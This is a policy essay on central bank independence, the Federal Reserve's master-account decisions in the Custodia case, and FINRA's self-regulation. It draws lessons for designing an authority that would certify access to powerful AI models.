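A policymaker's concern for its reputation can help make a promise of low inflation credible. Barro and Gordon assumed that after a broken promise people expect the higher inflation for one period and then trust the policymaker again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation therefore reduces the policymaker's losses by 8 this year and raises them by 8 next year. Let q be the weight that the policymaker gives to next year's losses compared with this year's. Since q is less than 1, the policymaker always gains by breaking the promise, so nobody believes it. With these numbers, the lowest inflation that a policymaker can credibly promise is 4(1 − q)/(1 + q), which is about 0.2 if q is 0.9, but 1.3 if q is 0.5, perhaps because an election is near. Lower inflation would be credible if people withheld their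 trust for longer, but a policymaker who expects to be in office for many years could still credibly promise lower inflation than one who may soon be out.

A government could also appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, as the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985. A banker who acts as if a were 4 will choose inflation of 1. The loss, measured by the public's preferences, is then only 0.5. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) discussed how, once people have signed contracts that assume low inflation, the typical voter would like to replace this banker with one who tolerates more inflation. The appointment therefore works only if the banker is hard to dismiss, which is the economic argument behind for-cause protection. However, a banker who cares mostly about inflation may do too little in a recession.

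The model leaves a good deal out. Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice-chair of the Fed, doubted that central bankers try to fool the public as it assumes. Barro and Gordon admitted that economists had no very convincing explanation of why steady inflation is so costly, although they assumed this in their formula. *"Rules Rather Than Discretion" After Twenty Five Years* notes that the later literature explains why a central banker would protect a reputation but includes remarkably little on how anyone acquires one, a problem a new authority would face from the start.

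### How Congress designed the Fed

Congress created the Fed in 1913 and in 1977 gave it its current goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The statute contains no figure for inflation, and the Fed chose its own target of 2% in 2012, so it partly decides what its goals mean as well as how to reach them.

The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. A president who filled seats only when terms ended would appoint two governors in four years and would need a second term to appoint a majority. Many governors leave early, so presidents usually appoint more. The president also chooses one governor as chair for four years, with the Senate's consent.

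The governors share decisions on interest rates with the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks, five of whom vote at any one time alongside the seven governors. Each regional bank's directors choose its president, and neither the US president nor the Senate votes on the choice. But the governors must approve each appointment, so a US president who controlled a majority of the governors could in time influence the regional votes too.

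The Fed doesn't depend on Congress for an annual budget. It earns interest on its holdings of government bonds, charges banks for services, pays its own costs and sends what is left to the Treasury. When higher interest rates led to losses from 2022, it recorded them as a claim on its future profits and kept operating without asking Congress for money. A hostile committee therefore can't shrink the Fed's staff by cutting an appropriation. Congress can still amend the Federal Reserve Act, and the Fed's chair has to testify before Congress twice a year.

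### How Britain separated the goal from the means

Before May 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set interest rates after a monthly meeting with the governor of the Bank of England. On May 6, days after Labour won a general election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank would set rates instead. The Independent reported at the time that he said people increasingly suspected short-term politics had dominated rate decisions. The Bank of England Act 1998 put the change into law.

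Under the act, ministers define price stability and must restate the definition at least once a year. The Bank then chooses the interest rate to achieve it, an arrangement economists call instrument independence. A nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets the rate by majority vote and publishes its minutes and votes. Five members are Bank officials, and the chancellor appoints the other four from outside. A Treasury official attends but cannot vote. The Bank may remove a member only with the chancellor's consent and on limited grounds, such as prolonged absence or unfitness. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter to the chancellor. The Bank pays for this work with a compulsory levy on banks, which in 2024 replaced a rule that banks keep interest-free deposits with it.

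The Treasury kept a power to override the Bank by giving it directions on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. It must do so by an order laid before Parliament, which lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it, and after three months even if they do. Spiegel (1998), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, pointed out that such vague wording could let a government intervene in the disputes where independence matters most. But ministers would have to use the power in public and defend it to Parliament, and no government is known to have used it.

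Ministers can also change the target. In December 2003 the chancellor moved it from 2.5% on one price index to 2% on another. Despite the lower figure, this loosened the target by a little under half a point, because the old index had usually risen almost a full point faster than the new one. Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010) reported in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?* that the inflation rate built into distant bond prices rose by about 0.4 points as investors responded to the change. The British design therefore leaves ministers with plenty of power over inflation, but they have to use it openly and for the whole economy at once.

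The Bank of England's independence has weaker legal protection than the Fed's in that Parliament can repeal the 1998 act by a simple majority, and no British court could stop it. Constitutional law therefore can't be the main reason for any credibility the Bank has.

### What bond prices showed in 1997

Brown's announcement gave economists an unusually good test because it changed, in a single day, who set interest rates. The British government sells ordinary bonds, which pay fixed sums, and index-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. The gap between their yields is roughly the inflation that investors expect, plus a premium for the risk that they are wrong.

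Spiegel compared pairs of bonds that matured at about the same time. On May 2, the last trading day before the announcement, the bonds maturing in 2016 implied average inflation of 3.85% a year. On May 6 they implied 3.51%. This fall of 0.34 points was about ten times the standard deviation of daily movements in the preceding months. The fall was smaller for bonds maturing in 2006 (0.24 points) and 2001 (0.15 points), as one would expect if investors thought the reform would matter most in the long run. Over two weeks, the inflation implied by the longest bonds fell by 0.6 points.

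The same measure had moved by only 0.01 points on the day after the vote, which suggests that the Labour victory did not cause the fall. Brown also raised the interest rate by a quarter of a point on May 6, which might have lowered expected inflation, but forecasters had predicted a rise of at least that size, so it was probably not much of a surprise. Labour had promised some reform of the Bank during the campaign, and investors may have priced in part of the effect beforehand, so Spiegel treated the estimate as a lower bound. The estimate still comes from a single event, and it measures what investors believed rather than what the Bank later did.

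Gürkaynak and colleagues looked at the inflation that investors were pricing in for a single year almost a decade away. This measure fell by 0.75 percentage points on the day of the announcement. It had hardly moved in October 1992, when the government adopted an inflation target of 2.5% but left the chancellor in charge of interest rates. Investors apparently gave the target little weight while a politician decided whether to meet it.

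Gürkaynak and colleagues then tested whether ordinary economic news affected the distant measure. If investors trust a central bank to return inflation to its target, a bad month for prices should not change what they expect ten years later. For each day with an important announcement, they checked whether the distant measure moved with the gap between the published figure and the forecast. Between 1993 and April 1997, four of seven kinds of British news had clear effects. A one-standard-deviation upward surprise in core retail prices raised expected inflation a decade away by 0.026 percentage points. From July 1998 to 2005, after the Bank of England became independent, that effect was gone. Only retail sales still had a significant effect, and it was in the opposite direction from what a fear of inflation would produce.

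The American results complicate the case for independence. Between 1998 and 2005 the Fed was independent but had no numerical target, and five of seven kinds of US news moved the distant measure. Sweden had a target and a central bank that set its own rates, and its results resembled Britain's after 1997. This suggests that investors want both a clear goal and someone they trust to pursue it. The comparison covers only three countries, though, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. Brown's reform also brought published votes and new reporting duties, and nobody can separate their effect from that of independence.

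Actual inflation fits the investors' judgment reasonably well. British consumer price inflation averaged 2% from May 1997 to May 2022, according to the Economics Observatory. It rose above 11% later in 2022, after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Independence didn't prevent this rise, but the government left the Bank in charge of bringing inflation down.

### Comparisons across countries

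In the best-known comparison between countries, Alesina and Summers scored 16 rich countries from 1 to 4 for the independence of their central banks. They averaged two earlier indexes, which covered questions such as who appointed the governor, whether ministers had to approve decisions and how easily governments could borrow from the bank. They then compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the highest scores, and 8.5% in Spain and 7.6% in New Zealand, which had the lowest. Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, but there was no clear relationship between independence and growth or unemployment. If independence caused the lower inflation, it seemed to do so with almost no harm to growth or employment.

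Central bank independence may not itself cause low inflation. Alesina and Summers noted that Germans might dislike inflation because of the hyperinflation of the 1920s, and might have set up an independent bank for the same reason. *Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen, 1995) argues that independence survives only if a powerful group wants low inflation, and that banks and other financial firms are often that group. Once Posen controlled for how strongly the financial sector opposed inflation, independence no longer predicted inflation rates.

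Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, studied inflation from 1973 to 1994 in a larger sample of 62 countries. After controlling for openness to trade, political stability, past inflation and how badly governments needed the revenue from inflation, they found that the legal independence of the central bank made almost no difference. They also found little role for financial-sector opposition, so their results weaken both Posen's explanation and the original one. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* adds that some studies mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. A central bank that has to defend a fixed exchange rate has little freedom to choose its own inflation rate, even if it is legally independent.

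Another weakness is that most indexes of central bank independence score only what the law says. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) pointed out that actual independence also depends on informal arrangements, the quality of a bank's research department and the personalities of the people in charge. Higher scores on the paper's legal index were associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in poorer ones.

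Many governments reformed their central banks anyway. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* counts no advanced economy with a strongly independent bank in the 1980s and 13 in 2003, while the number of developing economies with weakly independent banks fell from 32 to 6. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, used such reforms to study where independence makes a difference. They expected little effect where politicians already faced strong checks, because policy there was already fairly good, or where politicians faced almost none, because they could ignore the new law. Zimbabwe, for example, gave its central bank more independence in 1995 and later had ruinous inflation. The data broadly fitted this prediction, with inflation falling most clearly after reforms in countries with moderate checks on politicians. However, the difference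 between countries with moderate and weak checks was not statistically reliable, and governments often introduced independence together with other measures against inflation.

Acemoglu and colleagues also found signs of what they call a seesaw effect, in which politicians who can no longer please supporters by printing money may find other ways to please them. After Colombia and Argentina made their central banks independent in the early 1990s, inflation fell but government spending rose as a share of the economy.

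The 1997 evidence deserves more weight than the comparisons between countries, because a country's culture and politics could hardly have changed over a holiday weekend. It shows that changing who decides can alter what people expect, though the comparisons suggest that a statute alone can't do this in every country.

### Presidents and the Fed

The Fed's history supports the same caution. By the 1940s its governors already had 14-year terms and could be removed only for cause. Yet in 1942 they agreed to help pay for the war by keeping the interest rate on long-term government bonds at or below 2.5%, and they kept doing so after the war ended. To hold the rate down, the Fed had to buy any bonds that investors would not hold at that rate. This put new money into the economy whether or not prices were already rising.

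Inflation jumped after the Korean War began in June 1950, and the Fed wanted to stop supporting bond prices. In January 1951 President Truman summoned its whole interest-rate committee to the White House. The administration then announced that the committee had promised to continue the support. The committee had made no such promise, and Marriner Eccles, a governor and former chair, gave the Fed's record of the meeting to the press. On March 4 the Treasury and the Fed announced an agreement, now known as the Treasury-Fed Accord, that freed the Fed to set interest rates with inflation in mind. Congress did not change the law. The Fed gained its practical independence because its officials were willing to argue in public and the Treasury gave way.

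President Nixon showed how a president could put pressure on the Fed without dismissing anyone. In 1970 he made his long-time adviser Arthur Burns its chair. White House recordings capture him urging Burns to expand the money supply before the 1972 election, and his aides planted a false story in the press that Burns wanted a large pay rise. The Fed eased policy, and Nixon was re-elected. Price controls held back some of the inflation for a while, but by the end of 1974 consumer prices were rising about 12% a year. Economists disagree about how much of this to blame on Nixon. Oil prices had soared in 1973, and Burns sincerely doubted that higher interest rates could do much about inflation caused by unions and large companies.

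Thomas Drechsel tried to measure the effect of such pressure in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024). He collected records of presidents' contacts with Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, then used what historians know about Nixon and Burns to separate pressure from ordinary consultation. He found that pressure for lower interest rates raised prices for years without increasing output, much as Barro and Gordon's model predicts. The estimate depends heavily on Nixon's behaviour. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, Francesco Bianchi and colleagues studied Trump's tweets about the Fed during his first term. Expected interest rates fell slightly in the minutes after he criticised it, which suggests that traders thought the Fed might give in.

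The pressure on the Fed in 2025 and 2026 went much further. Besides trying to dismiss Lisa Cook, Trump repeatedly demanded faster and deeper rate cuts. In January 2026 the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the chair, and served the Fed with subpoenas. Trump also threatened to fire Powell if he did not leave the board when his term as chair ended in May, according to the Associated Press. The department dropped the investigation in late April, which removed a major obstacle to the Senate confirming Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice as chair. Warsh took office on May 22 (Khaleej Times, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook*, 2026), and Powell stayed on as a governor.

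The Fed had cut its main rate three times in late 2025 as the job market weakened, and outsiders cannot tell whether the pressure played any part. It then left the rate unchanged through the first half of 2026, despite Trump's demands. Because board members serve staggered terms, Trump could replace the chair but needed another vacancy to appoint a majority of the board. Removing Cook would have created that vacancy. The episode also showed that an administration can threaten officials with prosecution as well as dismissal, and a for-cause clause does not protect them from prosecution.

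### What an access authority could copy

Time inconsistency would affect access certification. A hospital that wants to use a powerful model might have to spend heavily on security to meet the published criteria. Officials could then demand something more, or withhold the certificate to win a political favour. A hospital that expects this will not spend the money. A promise to keep to the criteria could be more believable from an authority with a long life and a reputation to protect than from a White House office that might change its policy within weeks.

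The flood plain example suggests a different problem, which independence would not solve. Once a hospital depends on a model to defend its network, suspending its access for breaking the rules could put patients at risk. The authority might reasonably hesitate to suspend it, and hospitals that foresee this could neglect the rules. The threat of suspension would be more believable if the authority had a milder substitute ready, such as access through a supervised provider.

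Inflation is much easier to check than the quality of access decisions. Statisticians outside the Bank of England publish the inflation rate every month, anyone can compare it with the target, and the governor has to explain a large miss. An access authority would have no comparable number. A year without a serious AI-assisted attack could mean that it chose users well, that it refused nearly everyone, or that the country was lucky. The harm from wrong refusals is even harder to see, because nobody records the software flaws that a rejected laboratory would have found. People also disagree about how much risk to accept so that more people can use a powerful model, whereas most agree that inflation should be low and steady.

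The authority could publish figures about its own work, such as how long decisions take and how often appeals succeed. It could also give a second panel a sample of old applications with the names removed and report how often the two panels agree. This would test fairly directly whether it treats like cases alike. These measures would help outsiders detect favouritism but not judge the criteria, since two panels could agree on a bad standard. An authority under pressure to meet deadlines could also meet them by refusing every difficult case.

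A central bank setting interest rates also has less opportunity for favouritism than a certifying authority would, because one rate applies to the whole economy, whereas a certificate goes to a named organisation whose rivals may not have one. The Fed's decisions about who may hold an account with it are a closer parallel to certification.

The British division of labour could transfer better than the Fed's structure. The president or Congress would set and publish the level of acceptable risk, and the authority would decide individual applications. Any override would be public, temporary and general, so a president could tighten the rules for everyone in an emergency but could not add or remove a single company. An elected official would remain responsible for the policy, which answers part of Chief Justice Roberts's concern about accountability. After *Slaughter*, however, a president who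 disliked the authority's decisions could probably dismiss its members instead of using the override, and the statute could not force the president to use it.

Britain's experience between 1992 and 1997 weighs against relying on published criteria alone, since investors did not trust the inflation target while the chancellor set interest rates. The comparison is inexact because a rejected applicant could ask a judge to enforce criteria written into a US statute, whereas no one could sue the chancellor for missing the target. Courts would have to provide some of the credibility that the Bank of England gained from setting rates itself.

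Congress could copy the Fed's freedom from annual budgets more easily than its governors' protection from dismissal. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Fed under a standing law instead of yearly appropriations. An access authority would have no bond portfolio to provide income, so it would probably need to charge fees. If three or four developers paid most of those fees, the authority would depend for its funding on the companies whose products it controlled access to, instead of on Congress.

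The seesaw effect is a further risk. A president who could not influence certificates might instead threaten a company with export controls, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, or with exclusion from government contracts. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit how those powers could be used to control access to models.

If Posen is right, the authority would also need powerful supporters who wanted it to be impartial. Banks and bondholders lose money when inflation rises, so they have a reason to defend an independent central bank. Organisations that already hold certificates might prefer an authority that keeps their competitors out. Applicants still waiting for access would gain the most from fair decisions, but they would be scattered across hospitals, universities and small companies with little in common.

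## How the Federal Reserve decides who may hold an account

When a firm applies for an account with the Fed, officials judge its risks under published guidelines, which set no deadline for a decision. A firm they refuse may have to buy the services the account provides from a competitor. In a case that ended in November 2026, the courts let the Fed refuse a bank that meets every legal requirement.

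### What an account gives a bank

When someone pays a customer of another bank, the Fed can settle the payment by lowering the balance in one bank's account at the Fed and raising it in the other's. A bank needs this account, called a master account, to use the Fed's wire transfers, cheque clearing and direct deposit of wages. A full account can also earn interest and give access to short-term loans. In 2024 the Fed's payment services moved more than $4.5 trillion a day, according to a judge's opinion included in Custodia Bank's (2026) Supreme Court filing.

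A bank without a Fed account can pay a bank that has one, called a correspondent, to move money for it. The correspondent charges fees, may compete for the same customers and can end the arrangement. It also cannot provide every service, because the Fed's rules require each bank to settle its large wire transfers in its own account. Judge Timothy Tymkovich, dissenting in the Tenth Circuit's *Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2026), called the refusal of an account "akin to a death sentence", which is a little strong because Custodia operated through a correspondent for a time.

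Any deposit-taking bank with a state or federal charter is legally eligible for an account. The regional Reserve Bank, in practice its president, then decides whether to grant one. Commercial banks elect three of the six directors who choose that president. Custodia argued that this gave its competitors power over it, but the courts disagreed because none of the six directors may represent a commercial bank.

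### The 2022 guidelines

In August 2022 the Fed's Board of Governors, which oversees the Reserve Banks, issued its *Guidelines for Evaluating Account and Services Requests*, which give the Reserve Banks six principles for assessing applications. The applicant must be legally eligible and have a sound legal basis for its business. Its account must not create undue risk to the Reserve Bank, the payment system or financial stability. The account also must not interfere with monetary policy or help criminals such as money launderers.

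Each principle comes with things to check, such as the applicant's capital, its defences against cyberattack and its staff training. The stability principle also covers the risk that an account holder could drain deposits from ordinary banks in a panic. Money at the Fed is perfectly safe, so people might rush to move their deposits to a bank that held little else.

How closely the Reserve Bank looks depends mostly on who already supervises the applicant.

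| Tier | Eligible applicants | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federally insured banks and credit unions | Streamlined |
| 2 | Uninsured institutions under federal supervision, if the Fed also oversees any parent company | Intermediate |
| 3 | All other uninsured institutions | Strictest |

A Reserve Bank may refuse an applicant in Tier 1 or accept one in Tier 3. It can also approve an account with conditions, such as a cap on the balance, and later add restrictions or close the account if the conditions fail.

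Applicants had asked for a deadline for reviews, but the Board refused to set one. It said that applicants differ too much for a single timeline and that a deadline could make Reserve Banks reject complicated firms before understanding them. KPMG noted that Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, had warned against expecting faster reviews. The Board also declined to publish decisions, saying that applicants' identities were confidential. A few months later, Congress overrode the Board by requiring a public database of applications and their outcomes.

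The Reserve Banks also have wide discretion. Legal eligibility "does not bestow a right" to an account, and a Reserve Bank should consider whether an approval would set an awkward precedent, so it could refuse one firm because of other firms that might apply later.

### Custodia's application

In 2019 Wyoming created a special charter for banks that serve cryptocurrency companies. These banks may take dollar deposits and look after digital assets, but they cannot lend, and they must back all their deposits with cash or similarly liquid assets. Custodia, which has this charter, applied to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City for an account in October 2020. The application was a one-page form, which the Fed said it usually processed in five to seven business days. In January 2021 officials confirmed that Custodia was eligible and told it there were "no showstoppers".

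Custodia's weakness was that only Wyoming supervised it, so in August 2021 it also applied to join the Federal Reserve System, which would have brought federal supervision. It was still waiting for an account in June 2022, when it sued over the delay, arguing that a statute required a decision within one year (*ABA files amicus brief urging Tenth Circuit to affirm dismissal*, ABA Banking Journal, 2024). That August, the Federal Reserve issued its new guidelines, which put Custodia in Tier 3. In November, FTX, a fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed.

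On January 27, 2023, the Board rejected Custodia's application for membership, and a few hours later the Kansas City Fed refused it an account. The process had taken 27 months. The Kansas City Fed said that Custodia's unprecedented business model, focused narrowly on crypto-assets, was probably inconsistent with safe banking. Custodia also had no federal supervisor, and the Reserve Bank did not consider Custodia's processes strong enough to make up for that.

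Custodia was refused the account partly because it lacked the supervision that the Board had denied it the same day. Both refusals could still have been right if the business was unsafe. But Custodia had tried to meet the Fed's main concern, and its only other way to move up from Tier 3 was federal deposit insurance, which it had also sought.

It is also unclear how much of the decision the Kansas City Fed made itself. Tymkovich wrote that the Board told the Kansas City Fed to refuse after FTX failed, and then edited the draft letter. The majority described a smaller role for the Board, relying on an email in which the Board said it had "no concerns" about the plan to refuse.

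### The court rulings

After the refusal, Custodia dropped its complaint about delay and claimed a right to an account. It did not challenge the Fed's reasons, so no court examined whether they were good.

The case depended on two statutes. Under the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, a Reserve Bank "may receive" deposits from banks. The Monetary Control Act of 1980 opened the Fed's services to nonmember banks, providing that the services "shall be available to nonmember depository institutions". Custodia argued that a bank cannot use the services without an account, so the Fed must give one to every eligible bank that asks.

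The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected this argument by two votes to one in October 2025. Judge David Ebel reasoned that "may" gives the Reserve Banks a choice, and that the 1980 wording, which appears in a list of principles for setting fees, only ended the exclusion of non-members as a class. He compared this to a law school that has to open its doors to women but need not admit every woman who applies. Tymkovich answered in dissent that a statement about a class covers all its members, just as "ducks are birds" means that all ducks are birds. He argued that the majority's reading would let a Reserve Bank accept non-members as a class and then turn them away one by one.

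The ruling also leaves a rejected bank with little chance of review. The claim against the Board failed because the Board's email was only advice and the Kansas City Fed made the final decision. The claim against the Kansas City Fed failed because Custodia had asked for mandamus, a court order that can compel an official to perform a fixed duty but not to use discretion differently. Tymkovich concluded that any discretion would in practice escape review. The Kansas City Fed's lawyer denied seeking unreviewable discretion but, when the judges asked, could not name another way for a bank to bring its case to court. Since Custodia had claimed only an absolute right to an account, the majority did not have to decide what would happen to a bank that could prove bias.

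The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in March 2026, although three judges wanted to. The Supreme Court refused to take it on November 16, according to the docket for *Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2026). The ruling remains in force, but the Supreme Court did not endorse its reasoning.

### Limited accounts

In December 2025, while the case went on, the Fed asked for comments on a limited "payment account" that a firm could use only to settle its own payments. The firm could not use it to settle payments for other banks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Proposes Skinny Master Accounts* (2026). The account would pay no interest and allow no borrowing, and the Fed's systems would automatically reject any payment that would overdraw it. The overnight balance could not exceed the lower of $500 million and 10% of the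 firm's assets, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Board Proposes "Payment Account" Prototype To Facilitate Payments Innovation*.

In March 2026, before the Fed had settled on a policy, the Kansas City Fed gave a one-year account with tailored restrictions to Kraken Financial, the banking arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Kraken had applied five years earlier and was the first crypto company to get an account, according to The Standard's *Fed proposes limited payment accounts for fintechs, others*.

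The Board voted 6–1 in May to formally propose the payment account (Aschettino, 2026, *What Fed's Fast Track To Account Access Means For Fintechs*). The day before the proposal's release, President Trump signed an order asking the Fed to explore wider access. The order may have added pressure, but the Fed had floated the idea five months earlier. Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal because he saw too few safeguards against money laundering by firms the Fed does not supervise (ABA Banking Journal, 2026, *Fed releases formal proposal to create ‘skinny’ master accounts*). Other critics want a better plan for account holders that fail (Law360, *Fed's 'Skinny' Accounts Need Failure Safeguards, Critics Say*).

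A limited account would not satisfy Custodia. The bank told the Supreme Court that it needed interest on its balance, according to The Block's *Supreme Court rejects Custodia Bank's bid for Fed master account* (2026). It had also planned to keep its customers' dollars at the Fed, which the 10% cap would largely prevent.

The proposal also lengthened the wait for some applicants, because the Board encouraged Reserve Banks, for consistency, to pause decisions on Tier 3 applications until it had finished with the proposal. A 120-day deadline passed in September without any public conclusions, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Deadline Passes as Payment Access Debate Continues* (2026). No final rule on the accounts appears to have followed by early December. On December 1 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised a narrower change, which lets banks and credit unions use intermediaries for transfers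 through FedNow, its instant-payment service.

### How much discretion the Fed needs

Custodia Bank's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argued that unappointed regional officials can now override a state's decision to charter a bank. The law firm Winston Taylor, which represented a crypto trade group, argued in *Challenging A Framework That Lets Discretion Override Statutory Access* that discretion leaves even the firms it currently favors insecure. It pointed out that federal supervisors cut many crypto firms off from banking between 2022 and 2025 and then reversed every one of those measures within about a year.

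The Fed replies that it must protect a payment system that every other bank depends on, and that a firm can meet the legal definition of a bank and still be dangerous. Few applicants had tested this position before. Of the 540 institutions with accounts at the Kansas City Fed in November 2023, only one lacked both federal insurance and a federal supervisor, and it had both when it opened its account. Tymkovich thought the Fed could manage risky banks by requiring larger balances and limiting transfers. The payment account suggests he was at least partly right, though such limits do little to stop a bank from laundering money in small amounts.

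Established banks have mostly supported strict treatment of newcomers. When the Board consulted on its guidelines, it received 281 copies of a form letter that repeated the views of traditional banks' trade associations. The American Bankers Association defended the Reserve Banks' discretion in Custodia's case, then criticised the Kansas City Fed for using that discretion to admit Kraken before the Board had decided its policy. Volkova (2026), in *Community banks push back on Fed's 'skinny' account proposal*, reported that more than two dozen community banks objected to the payment account partly because it could put them at a competitive disadvantage. Established banks may be right about the risks, but they would have a competitive reason to warn of them even if they were wrong.

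The Fed has a good case for judging unusual applicants individually, but a much weaker one for doing so without any time limit. The Board objected to a single timeline for all applicants, yet it had just divided them into three tiers and could have set a different timeline for each.

### Lessons for access to AI models

An authority that certified access to AI models could copy the tiers, but it would learn less from existing supervision. Bank supervisors already check capital and controls on money laundering, which are much of what the Fed wants to know. A hospital's inspectors may not know whether its staff could misuse a model that finds software flaws. New security companies and university laboratories might have no relevant supervisor and would be placed in the strictest tier however careful they were. They would need a route out of that tier that the authority could not close by itself,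 such as an audit by an accredited outside firm. The authority could also base tiers on how dangerous the model is, much as regulators of radioactive material sort licences by physical hazard.

The Fed's principles also show that officials can publish criteria without making decisions predictable. An applicant learns which subjects the Reserve Bank will consider but not how much risk is "undue". An AI authority could publish exact requirements for common cases. For example, a hospital that kept specified logs, limited use to named staff and passed a security test would get a certificate. Officials would use their judgement in other cases.

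Limited access would suit applicants whom the authority cannot yet assess. The authority could start them with a one-year certificate, a cap on use, or access through a provider that monitors them. These limits are fairly easy to enforce. Limits on what a model will help with are harder to enforce because users may find a way around its safeguards, whereas the Fed can block an overdraft with simple arithmetic. Access through a provider could also recreate Custodia's problem if the provider sold services that competed with the applicant's.

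Delay would do more harm in AI than in banking. Mythos 5 followed the first Mythos model within three months, so an applicant that waited 27 months would probably receive permission to use an obsolete model. Each tier should have its own deadline, which the authority could extend once if it gives written reasons. A policy review should not pause the deadline, because officials could then avoid any deadline by announcing a review.

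Custodia did receive reasons, but it learned much about the Board's role only by suing. If a White House official or a rival company lobbied an AI authority over an application, the authority should have to record the contact and show the applicant the record, except for any classified details.

If Congress wrote that the authority "may" certify users, judges hearing appeals could read the statute as they read the 1913 act. A safer statute would say that the authority "shall" certify any applicant that meets the criteria, and would let a court review both refusals and missed deadlines. Congress should also name one body whose decision is final. Otherwise a testing centre could say that it only gave advice, as the Fed's Board did, and a rejected applicant could spend years suing the wrong defendant.

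## FINRA and the plan to copy it for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit company that licenses American stockbrokers and punishes those who break its rules. It has more than 600,000 people on its register and admitted most of them by checking forms and marking exams, whereas the Fed judges unusual applicants for accounts one by one. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like FINRA for frontier models, and news emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Both plans copy FINRA's form of organisation but not its system for deciding who may practise.

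### How brokers came to regulate one another

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 to police the stock market. The exchanges already had rules for their own members, but thousands of dealers traded elsewhere, and the SEC had too few staff to watch them all. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations to write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered under the act the next year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

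The SEC at first meant to stay in the background. William O. Douglas, its chairman in the 1930s, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it (Frazier, 2026, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*). But the self-regulators left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and penalties. The SEC now must approve most FINRA rules before they take effect, and can rewrite them.

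Membership was also voluntary at first, but staying out was expensive because members could offer one another discounts that they refused to outsiders. Congress did not generally require brokerage firms to join a self-regulator until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). FINRA now oversees more than 3,200 firms, which fund it through charges on their revenue, trades and registered staff.

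According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and small, medium and large firms vote separately, so the largest firms can't fill every industry seat.

### One broker's path through the system

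Suppose a brokerage firm hires a graduate to sell shares and bonds. She may already have passed FINRA's introductory exam, which any adult can take. The firm sponsors her for the main exam, which has 125 questions and a pass mark of 72%. It also sends in her fingerprints and a form that lists ten years of jobs and any criminal charges, customer complaints or bankruptcies. A felony conviction in the past ten years would disqualify her unless FINRA accepted a firm's plan to supervise her closely. She also has to register with the states where she does business.

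Much of the form then appears on BrokerCheck, a free public website. She has to report new complaints and charges, usually within 30 days, and take some training every year. If she leaves, the firm has 30 days to tell FINRA why. Her exam result normally expires after two years outside the industry.

Suppose a customer complains that a broker traded without permission. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but it can demand the broker's records and testimony and bar her from the industry if she refuses. Most cases end in a settlement. If hers does not, a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people from the industry decide the case. She can appeal to a council within FINRA and then to the SEC, which can uphold, change or cancel the penalty. Appealing to the SEC does not automatically suspend the penalty, as the court noted in *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026). After the SEC rules, she can go to a federal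 appeals court.

These appeals can take years. Frank Black has spent 14 years fighting a fine and a lifetime ban. According to his lawyers' account, the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* (2026), the case began with 16 personal emails that his firm had failed to keep. The SEC eventually lifted the ban and cut the penalty, but a ban that takes years to lift can still end a career. A lawyer for other brokers has called SEC review "symbolic at best" because the SEC relies on the record that FINRA compiled, though Black's case suggests that this is too strong.

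### What FINRA missed

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff confessed to a fraud in which customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. His firm had been a member of FINRA or its predecessor since 1960, and he had helped run the predecessor. In February 2009 the SEC accused Allen Stanford, who also owned a member firm, of fraudulently selling about $7 billion in certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua.

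A committee of FINRA's board investigated both failures and reported in September 2009. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources gave FINRA credible information that Stanford's certificates might be fraudulent. Staff hesitated partly because they were unsure whether an offshore bank's certificates counted as securities, which FINRA regulates. Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority over, but the committee found that examiners had come across facts about his firm that they should have pursued.

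FINRA set up an office to detect fraud and another to handle tips from whistleblowers, and it trained examiners to check with outside parties that customers' assets existed. The committee also wanted FINRA to have authority over investment advisers, but Congress never granted it.

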